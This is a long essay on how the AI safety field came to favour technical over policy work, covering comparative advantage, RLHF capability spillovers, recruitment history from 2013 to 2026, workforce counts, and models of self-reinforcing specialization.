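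The advice also uses the term "personal fit", which 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines as roughly a person's chance of excelling in a particular job. Somebody can therefore have excellent personal fit for several jobs at once. Comparative advantage also depends on what the rest of a community does, as Todd's *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing a career?* (2018) illustrates with an imaginary pair, Carlie and Dave.

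*Comparative advantage in the talent market* warns that people often compare themselves with the wrong group. Its example is someone who decides against starting new projects because his friends all want to do that and seem better at it, although it could still be his comparative advantage across the whole community. A mathematician at MIRI could make a similar mistake. She might be the best suited to politics among her colleagues, but better suited to alignment when compared with everyone who might work on AI policy. Both comparisons could be correct, so she needs to know which of these people will do the work if she doesn't.

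By 2017, 80,000 Hours was also recruiting for policy and presenting the need as urgent. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Brundage, an FHI researcher, about who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent an arms race. Brundage had also just written 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which described the roles to aim for and how to get into them.

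*The career and the community* (2019) notes that politics had become a recommended career path only in the previous few years. It raises the concern that a country might be ready for a political campaign just when everyone who could have run it had changed careers. So for part of this period, readers who wanted to work on the politics of AI had much less guidance than those who wanted to work on the mathematics.

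### When policy has no place for you yet

A few months after the Brundage interview, Carrick Flynn (2017) explained in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* why most people who answered such a call would struggle to find useful work. Flynn had been the main recruiter at FHI for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. He had met many talented people and didn't know what to do with most of them.

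He thought nobody yet knew which policies to push for. It was too early to say whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, whether the law should hold developers strictly liable for accidents, or whether intellectual property rules for machine learning should be tighter or looser. He considered guessing dangerous, because it is hard to pass a law that reverses one you have recently lobbied for, and easier to start an arms race than to stop one. Apart from a few safe recommendations, he believed policy work had to wait for research that would clarify these questions.

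Flynn called this "disentanglement" research, which means turning vague, connected questions into ones that ordinary researchers can study. He thought very few people could do it, and admitted that he had tried and failed. Institutions were also short of staff. FHI alone had four operations posts to fill within months, and without managers and administrators it was hard to build research groups that could hire anyone.

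Flynn was telling nearly everybody, including people with degrees in politics, that there was no place for them in policy yet. He wasn't saying that mathematicians were bad at policy. The two messages are easy to confuse because either could lead a mathematician to do mathematics, but they have different consequences.

If a mathematician is relatively worse at policy, she has a reason to stay in alignment for as long as that remains true, while a political scientist should start on policy now. But if policy can't yet absorb people, neither produces much there. In the invented example with the two workers, her 4 units of power work and his 3 would both drop towards zero. She should still stay in alignment for now, but the political scientist can't do the policy work either, which removes the assumption that someone else will do it. The argument for specialization depends on that assumption.

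Around 2017, there was a real case for sending technical people to technical work, because alignment had unfilled posts while policy had too few posts for the people available. This seems a better argument than any based on mathematicians' lack of political talent, but it held only until policy organizations learned how to use more people.

Flynn advised people to prepare by pursuing graduate school, government jobs and other positions of influence. The time for acting might be short, and this would let them act quickly once the direction became clear. He listed expertise already in demand, including Chinese politics, international relations, law and economics. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a later piece of career advice, similarly suggested spending the first few years learning how government works and meeting people, and not pushing for a specific proposal,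 because it was easy to make things worse by accident.

Flynn's argument also gives some technically trained people a reason to leave alignment. He thought that talent for disentanglement was not strongly tied to other kinds of expertise, and his best example of someone with this talent was Bostrom, a philosopher. Suppose a researcher with a mathematics degree clarifies a policy question well enough for ten political scientists to start useful work a year earlier. At 3 units each, she has added 30 units of power work, whereas she could have produced only 4 by doing the same kind of work as them. She might fail, but Flynn said that the only good sign of this talent was having done such research before, so she would have to try it to find out.

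His post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", which makes it a poor guide to the years after 2017. He may still have been right about 2017 itself, when he was well placed to see who could find work.

### Safety research that makes AI more powerful

The case for technical work also assumes that this research contributes only to safety. Some of it may also make AI systems more powerful or profitable, which would bring about dangerous systems sooner. This side effect is called a capability spillover.

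The main dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, hoping it would lead to ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and it also turned out to be good for making chatbots.

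Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, sets out the case against this research in *What just happened?*. He describes how safety-minded researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in toy environments and then applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers its leader, John Schulman, arguing that it was alignment work because a model that can look things up will be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of both projects, and a researcher from the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

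The spillovers went beyond RLHF. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's push to build larger language models and argued that they would help alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, who also wanted language models that people could instruct, later moved to DeepMind and persuaded it to take large language models seriously. By Ngo's account, Christiano opposed the scaling strategy inside OpenAI but didn't criticize the company in public, and his reputation helped make its plans look like safety work.

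Ngo was there for part of this, and he counts himself among those who made these mistakes. Some of his account relies on memory and on what colleagues told him, and he admits that he no longer takes people's stated motives at face value. He argues more firmly that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't be trusted with great power, but he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

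*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano says that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. They weren't interested in how the method might fail with very capable systems, because they didn't expect it to work at all. He argues that someone had to build the simple version before anyone could study its failures or try something better. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, needed the same technical parts.

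He thought the spillover was small because safety researchers were a small fraction of the people in AI and weren't trying to speed it up, and because others would have developed RLHF before long. He also argued that holding RLHF back would make people underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. His "wild guess" was that his own work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

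Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that ChatGPT mostly showed how good language models had already become.

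The evidence on that point is messy. OpenAI had released two similar models shortly before ChatGPT, and only the later one had gone through full reinforcement learning. But another commenter pointed out that the earlier model had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, so it had used human feedback too. The later one may also have had different training data. Ngo and Habryka both cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as an example of how badly a chatbot behaves without RLHF, though Habryka relied on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

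Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than they first seemed to. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that without the ChatGPT release human-level AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka replied that this money would go more directly towards human-level AI than most investment, and guessed that it should count three to five times as much, which would raise the one or two weeks to between three and ten. He also thought there was some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, which an average would not show.

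These are guesses by two well-informed people, one of whom was judging his own work. The guesses also cover only one release, while Ngo's complaint is about a decade of decisions at three companies.

### What a spillover does to the comparison

Take the technical researcher from the invented example, who can produce 10 units of alignment work or 4 of power work in a year. Suppose the spillover from her research cancels part of its safety benefit:

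| Share of benefit cancelled | Net alignment units | Alignment units given up per unit of power work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 7 | 1.75 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 |
| 87% | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| 110% | −1 | less than zero |

The political scientist gives up a third of a unit of alignment work for each unit of power work. If his small amount of alignment work has no spillover, the researcher keeps her comparative advantage in alignment until spillovers cancel about 87% of her benefit. If a unit of either kind of work is equally valuable, however, she should move to power work once spillovers cancel more than 60%, even if she still has a comparative advantage in alignment. She should move sooner if power work is scarce. Above 100%, her alignment research does more harm than good, and doing no work would be better.

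A spillover can also make power concentration worse, because a more capable AI system is more useful to someone who wants to seize power. If 30% of her alignment benefit disappears and her research also undoes one unit of other people's power work, switching adds 4 units of power work and avoids undoing 1. She gives up 1.4 units of alignment work for each unit gained, instead of 1.75.

Nobody knows the right percentage, and it surely differs between projects. Someone who is very good at machine learning may produce both more safety progress and more spillover into capabilities research than a logician working on proofs. MIRI, worried about helping capabilities research, decided to keep its results private by default, which probably reduced its spillovers but also made its work harder for other researchers to use. The advice that technical people should do technical work is therefore too broad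 to be useful, since a mathematician and an engineer with the same political skills could still face quite different choices.

People also need to count the benefits and the harms in the same way. If another researcher would have developed RLHF a year later anyway, Christiano's work brought both its benefits and its harms forward by only a year. One commenter on his post argued that the work was then roughly neutral. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters a lot. That is fair, but then bringing the harms forward matters too, and one has to weigh it against the benefits.

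Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, pressed Ngo on this comparison. He thinks alignment progress will almost inevitably help companies sell AI, since many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults, so showing that the research sped up AI doesn't settle whether it did more harm than good. He also thinks today's systems could be much worse. They mostly don't do the damage they could, and many of them write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck.

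Another participant, Raemon, argued that companies will fix problems that are obvious and bad for business without help from people who care about safety. Someone replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on long before it is obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. But if Raemon is even partly right, a safety-minded engineer adds least by working on the alignment problems that companies most want solved, even if she is best at those.

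## Who was recruited, from 2013 to today

Career advice only reaches people who have already heard of a field. For much of AI safety's history, newcomers entered the field through a few workshops, camps, grants and training programmes, and the people running them had to decide which kinds of people to look for.

### Mathematicians first

MIRI held five research workshops in 2013, partly to find people to hire. Thirty-five researchers took part, and fifteen of them had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one joint doctorate in philosophy and computer science. Nobody had a doctorate in politics, law or economics. Three of the thirty-five were women.

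Between June and December, MIRI received 227 applications for future workshops, not counting spam and people who clearly couldn't do mathematical research. By the time it wrote its review of the year, it had processed 180 of them and judged 60 applicants promising. Of those 60, 23 had already attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had had little contact with MIRI before, so the workshops did bring in new people who could do the mathematics.

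A newcomer could meet that requirement by studying alone. Nate Soares worked through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses quickly enough to attend a workshop the same year. He and Benja Fallenstein both joined MIRI in April 2014 and went on to co-write its technical agenda. MIRI had listed Fallenstein, then at the University of Vienna, among the eight newcomers to its April 2013 workshop, along with Andrew Critch from Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt from Stanford.

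Mathematical talent was not enough, however. MIRI had hoped that outsiders would continue working on the problems by themselves, but fewer did than it expected. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, concluded that researchers made more progress when they thought of the work as Friendly AI research. Someone writing for a mathematics journal could work on a related problem that was no use for AI. MIRI had preferred mathematics partly because mathematicians might help without caring about the danger. This reason was now weaker, and MIRI had a reason to look for people who also shared its worries.

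In 2014 MIRI held only one research workshop and put most of its research effort into recruiting. It started MIRIx, a programme that helped mathematicians and computer scientists meet locally to study its research agenda. By March 2015 there were 14 active groups, and around 85 people had attended a MIRIx workshop. MIRI also co-sponsored SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers. SPARC taught effective altruism and introduced the students to MIRI's social circle, though it didn't teach MIRI's research. At least one former student later expressed serious interest in working at MIRI.

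MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) describes all this as part of a division of labour. MIRI wrote that its "comparative advantage" was in stating open technical problems and working towards solutions. As in its mid-2014 plan, it left most outreach to FHI and the other institutes, but it now also credited them with building coalitions, pitching the field to grantmakers and dealing with policymakers. In a footnote, MIRI added that AI clearly poses forecasting and political challenges too, and that it had chosen to specialize in the technical ones.

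This is closer to the modern argument than anything in MIRI's 2013 plan, because it mentions politics and identifies who is handling it. But most of the work MIRI assigned to others was still meant to help a new research field grow. The review also came two years after MIRI decided to concentrate on mathematics, so it can't show why MIRI did so.

### Harry Potter for olympiad contestants

In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives donors' money to projects meant to improve the long-term future, recommended $28,000 for an unusual recruitment effort. The money was to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction by Yudkowsky in which Harry tries to understand magic scientifically. MIRI had already called it a surprisingly effective outreach tool.

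The books were for the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. About 650 people were to receive them, at roughly $43 per person. The official record, Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), notes that a private donor paid for the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, had decided.

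Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who argued for the grant, explained his reasoning in the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommendations. He believed that olympiads select strongly for IQ and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants were young, mostly hadn't chosen a university yet, and could still change the direction of their lives. He had also noticed that many of the community's top people had joined after reading the book, including some of that round's grantmakers and grantees.

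That last observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Habryka was looking at readers who had joined. The book has had hundreds of thousands of readers, and it will have had no such effect on most of them. The community also already liked mathematics and science fiction, so many of its members may have been people who would have enjoyed the book anyway.

His case had little to do with comparative advantage. He wanted clever, flexible people who cared about the future, and he didn't say that the field needed mathematical skills more than other skills. An 18-year-old with those qualities might do just as well in politics. But olympiads are a place to find future mathematicians, so a search for general ability reached people with mathematical ability in particular.

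### Students of machine learning

By 2018 some newcomers were arriving through universities. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 13 participants for a weekend in Berkeley that July, which brought together research interns from MIRI and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley. One of the centre's participants was Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science.

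The following spring, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000 to spend less time teaching and more on alignment. Habryka doubted that Turner's research on measuring an AI system's impact on its surroundings would lead to much progress on the central problems. He recommended the grant partly because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and partly because he admired how Turner had entered the field. Like Soares, Turner had taught himself from textbooks. He had read a large number of them on mathematics, reviewed them on LessWrong, and started on open problems long before he had finished studying.

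Other grants in the same round supported people even earlier in their careers. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate. His plans included an AI safety reading group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. AI Safety Camp, which helps aspiring alignment researchers get started, received $25,000.

Recruits did not always need formal qualifications. Three people received $30,000 each for independent theoretical research. One had dropped out of MIT, and another was borrowing ideas from theoretical biology and the study of complex systems. MIRI researchers were to assess the quality of all three projects, so unconventional newcomers still had to do work that those researchers would respect.

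Larger training programmes came later, including MATS, which began training alignment researchers in 2021, and ARENA, which is for people who want to do technical safety work. Student groups also became part of the field, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, which dates from 2022. Compared with MIRI's early workshops, these programmes suited people who were better at running experiments on language models than at proving theorems, but the change made little difference to a political scientist with neither skill.

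### An invitation to mathematicians in 2026

Recruiters still appeal to mathematicians' existing expertise. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) states that he aims to recruit mathematicians. He organizes his survey by mathematical field, so that specialists in logic, probability, algebra or geometry can turn straight to their own. Each section ends with at least one open problem that a working mathematician can attempt without experience in AI safety.

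In the first section's example, two computer programs that can read each other's code play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each seems to be stuck waiting for a proof about the other. Ordinary arithmetic is strong enough to prove that if the statement "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, then it is true, because each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle to MIRI's self-rewriting program, any system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So a proof that both FairBots cooperate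 exists, and each program finds the proof it needs.

A real program can't search through proofs of every length, so it has to stop at some limit. Researchers know that two such programs will cooperate if the limit is high enough, and Levine asks how high it must be. A logician already has the training to work on this question, so she can switch to it with almost no effort.

Cooperation between programs, which Patrick LaVictoire worked on, was one of the three problems that advanced most at MIRI's April 2013 workshop. The FairBot theorem has six authors, including LaVictoire, Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. In 2026, an invitation to the rest of the profession begins with the same topic.

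Levine does think about power, and one of his main worries is that companies, states and armies may gradually come to consist mostly of AI agents. For now, he argues, these institutions serve human interests roughly because humans staff them. But he leaves the question of who decides what AI should do to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. That is a reasonable limit for a survey of mathematics, and the division of labour works if someone is also recruiting from those subjects.

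### Other disciplines came later

The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 round also included $17,900 for a two-day workshop in Europe on careers in AI governance. Alex Lintz and the other organizers called the field immature and hard to enter, and the fund agreed. The organizers planned to give participants some background and career advice and introduce them to each other. MIRI had begun running workshops for mathematicians more than six years earlier, in late 2012.

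About $294,000 of that round's grants went to technical alignment, including research, training and educational videos, and about $88,000 went to AI strategy and governance. The other $493,000 or so went to areas such as forecasting, biosecurity and rationality training. These totals are rough because some projects could fit in more than one category. The fund could choose only among applicants, so the ratio of more than three to one between alignment and governance funding may reflect who was already interested in AI safety as well as what the managers preferred.

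PIBBSS, which began in 2022, has looked for people from fields such as evolutionary biology, sociology, economics, law and neurology. By 2025 it had about 5 staff, compared with about 20 at MATS. Recruiting a sociologist this way doesn't necessarily add to political work, because she may use her sociology to study how groups of AI systems behave. The Horizon fellowships, which also began in the 2020s, are for people who want to work on policy itself.

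The delay is much less visible in the founding dates of organizations. Of those active in AI safety or AI governance in recent years, about ten technical and about eight non-technical ones were founded in 2016 or earlier. The Cambridge centre was founded in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. So places to do non-technical work existed fairly early, but they were slower to develop anything like MIRI's textbooks, local groups and summer camps for potential recruits.

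### How many people there are now

In 2022, a rough estimate put the field at 300 full-time workers on technical AI safety and 100 on everything else, such as policy, governance and advocacy. In September 2025, a new count put them at about 600 and 500 respectively. The technical workforce appears to have doubled in three years, and the non-technical workforce appears to have grown fivefold.

The second increase is probably exaggerated. The non-technical organizations that already existed in 2022 had an estimated 294 staff in 2025, so either they nearly tripled in size or the earlier estimate missed many of their staff. The other 195 people worked at organizations started since then, including 85 at three public bodies: the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Much of the recent growth therefore came from government hiring, and the field's own recruitment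 may have contributed little.

Both 2025 figures are estimates of staff at known organizations, based mostly on their websites. The technical figure includes some people at AI companies, in university groups and in government. It leaves out many academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and probably misses a good deal of work in China. The non-technical figure includes staff at campaign groups such as PauseAI and at broader institutes that also study present-day harms, but leaves out the policy staff at some leading AI companies.

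Corrections from people at two of the organizations suggest that technical workers outnumber non-technical ones by more than the count shows, though two cases can't settle the matter. The count listed 10 technical workers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone there put the number at about 18. It also listed 25 non-technical workers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where an employee thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work dealt specifically with governing very advanced AI.

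None of these figures shows what people studied. They classify people by their work, so a mathematician who writes policy papers counts as non-technical. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, but that label is self-chosen and doesn't show what degrees they hold. MIRI's figures for its 2013 workshops are unusually specific, but they cover only fifteen doctorates.

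In 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that probably around 1,000 people were working on AI alignment and control, more than in the 2025 count. (Control means keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad.) It didn't explain how it got this number. It may have included people at AI companies and universities whom the 2025 count missed, and the field may also have grown. The estimate leaves out governance and advocacy. For many other risks, 80,000 Hours put the number of people in the tens, and it gave a roughly similar figure for AI-driven power concentration.

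A thousand people is still a small field. The same article's guess is that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI, so there may be one person working on alignment and control for every ten building these systems. People who believe misalignment is the greatest danger can reasonably want more mathematicians and engineers because of that ratio, though alignment has far more people than most other problems.

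### Whom researchers work with

Roytburg and Miller studied the field's make-up by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, defining AI ethics as research on fairness, accountability and the harms AI is already doing. They classified the papers by keyword and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Safety had 2,874 papers, ethics had 2,959, and only 609 used terms from both.

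They then mapped the connections between the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers. About 83% of the connections joined people in the same category, well above the share they found when they shuffled the labels at random. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

This is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together, but weaker evidence about their training. Nine of the twelve conferences are for machine learning or language technology, so many of the ethics authors are probably computer scientists as well. A political scientist who publishes only in political science journals wouldn't appear in the study. The study therefore doesn't measure how rare such people are in AI safety, although it suggests that a safety researcher is unlikely to meet one while writing a conference paper.

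### What social scientists run into

Social scientists who find a place in the field may still struggle to do social science there. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. Among those surveyed, 32 were mostly technical, 26 studied how AI and people affect each other, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical or philosophical questions. The study is about research on human subjects, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. It doesn't cover hiring or include anyone who failed to get into the field.

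The researchers rated how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, trouble finding participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Worry about their careers averaged only 0.93. The ratings for time, funding and participants didn't differ significantly between disciplines. For most researchers, the main barriers to studying humans seem to be the time and money it takes.

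Studies of people can cost far more than computational ones. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another, a technical researcher, had fully planned a study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. It never happened because a major grant fell through. Even a researcher who thinks the human study is more valuable may choose to write several computational papers in the time it would take.

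Some interviewees also met resistance from the people they worked for. One student said mentors opposed research on human subjects. Another said their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores, so the student included social questions in a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. A student in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she wanted to be accepted as a theorist and feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. These accounts come from volunteers who were probably more interested in human research than most, so they can't show how common the problem is. In the survey, though, technical researchers reported working across disciplines significantly less than governance researchers or those who study AI and people together.

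Bo and colleagues also asked everyone to compare human studies with methods such as automated benchmarks for four possible dangers. For a serious danger that is already present, researchers who study AI and people together rated human studies 0.74 points more useful, and technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points more useful. Both preferences were weaker for more distant dangers. For a severe but distant danger such as human extinction, the study's statistical model implies a preference of about 0.41 points in the first group and almost none (0.09 points) among technical researchers.

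## How an early specialization can sustain itself

A self-reinforcing specialization is a focus that persists because it trains, attracts and selects people suited to it. The simplest explanation for AI safety's technical majority is that technical people suit the work, but the field could have ended up with that majority even if political recruits had been just as useful from the start, because its first members influence what newcomers learn, who applies and who gets in.

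### Practice makes equal people different

Even people with identical talents can gain by specializing. *Specialization and Human Capital* (Rosen, 1983) traces this to the fixed investment needed to learn a skill. Learning takes the same time whether a person then uses the skill one day a week or five, so the training is most worthwhile for someone who uses it all the time.

Suppose two equally talented people each have ten years, and each of two skills takes a year to learn. If both people learn both skills, they spend a combined four years on training and sixteen on work. If each learns only one, they spend two years on training and eighteen on work. Neither has a special gift for the skill they picked, so they could have chosen at random.

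Practice then widens the gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both people start out able to produce 4 units a year of either alignment work or power work, and that each full year of practice improves a skill by 10%. After five years, the practised skill is 61% greater, because 1.1⁵ = 1.61. The person who chose alignment can now produce 6.4 units of alignment work or 4 of power work a year, and the person who chose power can produce 4 units of alignment work or 6.4 of power work. To produce one unit of power work, the first gives up 1.6 units of alignment work and the second gives up 0.6. Each now has a comparative advantage in the textbook sense, which neither had at the start.

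Specializing makes the pair more productive. If both had split their time and improved each skill by only 5% a year, they would together produce 5.1 units of each kind of work instead of 6.4.

The technical researcher in the earlier examples could produce 10 units of alignment work or 4 of power work, a ratio of 2.5. An improvement of 10% a year from practice alone would produce that ratio in a little under ten years. So someone who finds that a veteran is 2.5 times as productive on alignment can't tell from her output how much of the difference is due to talent.

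Improvement with practice usually slows, and a skill can lose its value. A researcher who spent five years on the logic of self-rewriting programs gained skills of limited use for running experiments on language models. Technical work involves several different skills, and practice improves only the ones a person uses. Improvement through practice therefore keeps people in a style of research at least as much as it keeps them in misalignment.

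### Who applies, who gets in and who leaves

The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that the people in an organization become more alike through attraction, selection and attrition, even if nobody wants a uniform workforce. People apply to places where they expect to fit in, the organization picks the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave.

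Attrition is the easiest of these to overlook, since people who have left don't answer surveys of the field. Suppose an organization has eight technical and two political members and hires nobody for five years. If 10% of the technical members and 20% of the political ones leave each year, it will end up with 4.7 technical members and 0.7 political ones on average, which raises the technical share from 80% to 88%.

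*How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, an essay from within the effective altruism community, offers some evidence on attraction. It expresses concern about how career advisers "shuttle" newcomers towards a few favoured causes, including AI safety, and argues that most newcomers shouldn't immediately drop the careers they already had in mind. If a student gives up political science to retrain in machine learning, there is one more alignment researcher but one fewer person who might have understood legislatures. But advisers can steer people towards any kind of work, and 80,000 Hours was recruiting for AI policy by 2017.

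Schneider's idea is also about organizations, and a field contains many of them. Someone who feels out of place among logicians can move to a governance institute and still work on AI safety, so the field could become more varied even as each organization became more uniform.

### Judging unfamiliar work

Mentors and funders are best at judging the kind of work they know. This can hurt applicants who propose political work, even when the people judging them are completely fair.

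Suppose technical and political applicants have the same normal distribution of ability. A mentor accepts anyone she expects to be at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, a threshold that about 6.7% of each group actually meets. She has done technical research, so her impressions of technical applicants are off by about half a standard deviation, compared with a full standard deviation for political applicants.

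A sensible mentor knows that a dazzling impression is partly luck, so she moves each estimate back towards the average. The less reliable the impression, the further she should move it. With these numbers she keeps 80% of the distance from the average for a technical applicant and only 50% for a political one. A political applicant therefore has to look far more impressive to clear the same bar:

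| | Error in her impression | Share she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical applicants | 0.5 | 4.7% |
| Political applicants | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The mentor accepts nearly three times as many technical applicants as political ones, even though the two pools are equal in size and merit. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The effect depends on a high bar. If she accepted almost everyone, her uncertainty about the political applicants would help them, because she would reject fewer of them for looking weak. A fairly easy remedy is to add a political scientist to the panel, who could judge the political applicants as accurately as the mentor judges the technical ones.

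Something similar may happen in AI safety. Bo and colleagues, whose survey found technical researchers less keen on studies of people, attribute the field's disagreements about such studies largely to different ideas of what counts as evidence and to unfamiliarity with the methods. This is consistent with a specialization sustaining itself, though interviews and experiments with AI users are very different from work on who controls AI.

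They also cite the study of how people use computers as a precedent. That field grew out of computer science and engineering, and its researchers often sidelined or misread qualitative work. Getting such methods accepted took deliberate advocacy. Judging by that history, a field's founders can influence its standards for a long time, but those standards can eventually change.

Who judges the work would matter less if outsiders regularly checked the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the estimate is rough, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, without outside checks, a funder has to rely on her own sense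 of what good work looks like.

### How a field of ten might grow

A simple recruitment model shows how much the strength of these effects matters. In the model, a field starts with eight technical and two political members, and all potential recruits would be equally good at the job.

In the first version, recruits mirror the membership. The chance that the next recruit is technical equals the technical share, which is 80%. If she is technical, the field has nine technical members out of eleven. If she isn't, it still has eight. The expected share after she joins is

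0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11 = 8.8/11 = 0.8

and the same calculation works for every later recruit. The expected technical share stays at 80% however large the field becomes, with no difference in merit behind it. If the founders had been five and five, it would have stayed at 50%.

The share of technical people in any one field can differ from the expected 80%, mostly because of the field's first few recruits. The share eventually settles, and across many such fields the final shares would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. In about one field in fifty, technical people would end up in the minority.

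In the second version, each group's pull grows with the square of its share. There is some reason to expect this. People join a field partly to find colleagues, and a group of eight contains 28 possible pairs of collaborators while a group of two contains only one. With *t* technical and *p* political members, the chance that the next recruit is technical becomes

*t*² / (*t*² + *p*²) = 64/68 = 94%

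| Technical and political members | Next recruit technical, mirrored | Next recruit technical, squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 69% |
| 8 and 2 | 80% | 94% |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 99% |

Now the majority feeds on itself. Treat recruitment as a smooth flow, ignoring luck, and the field gains *p*²/*t*² political members for every technical one:

d*p*/d*t* = *p*²/*t*²

The solution keeps 1/*p* − 1/*t* constant. At the start that quantity is 1/2 − 1/8, or 3/8. As *t* grows without limit, 1/*t* shrinks to nothing, so *p* can only approach 8/3, or about 2.7. A field that starts with two political members never quite gets a third, even when it has thousands of mathematicians. (A real field might get lucky early on.)

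The two versions also differ in what happens when a funder tries to correct the imbalance. If the funder adds two political members, the field has eight technical members and four political ones. If recruits mirror the membership, the expected technical share drops to 67% and stays there. If pull grows with the square of each group's size, the next recruit is technical with probability 80%, the technical share starts climbing again, and the number of political members levels off at eight. In that version, the funder would have to add more than six political members at once to make the political share grow instead.

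Headcounts don't closely match either version of the model. By the rough counts for 2022 and 2025, the technical share fell from about 75% to about 55%. Part of that fall may be a counting error, and part came from hiring by governments, which have no reason to copy the field's existing make-up. The model describes a closed community that recruits people like its existing members, which fits AI safety in 2014 better than it fits the field now.

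### What it costs a scientist to change direction

Specialization lasts longer when changing subject is expensive. The best measurements of that cost come from other sciences.

The economist Kyle Myers studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects, but the NIH also sets aside about $2 million to $3 million at a time for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic of each call for proposals, then looked at who applied. If scientists apply for money to study nearby topics but pass it up for distant ones, their choices can be used to estimate how much money it would take to get them to switch.

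It takes a lot of money to get a scientist to change research direction. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would want to expect about $4 million before changing her research by 30%, a common amount in the data. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants. An earlier version of the research, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a one-standard-deviation change, which it called a small difference in direction, at four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

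Similarity to their past work affected scientists' decisions to apply to a call much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

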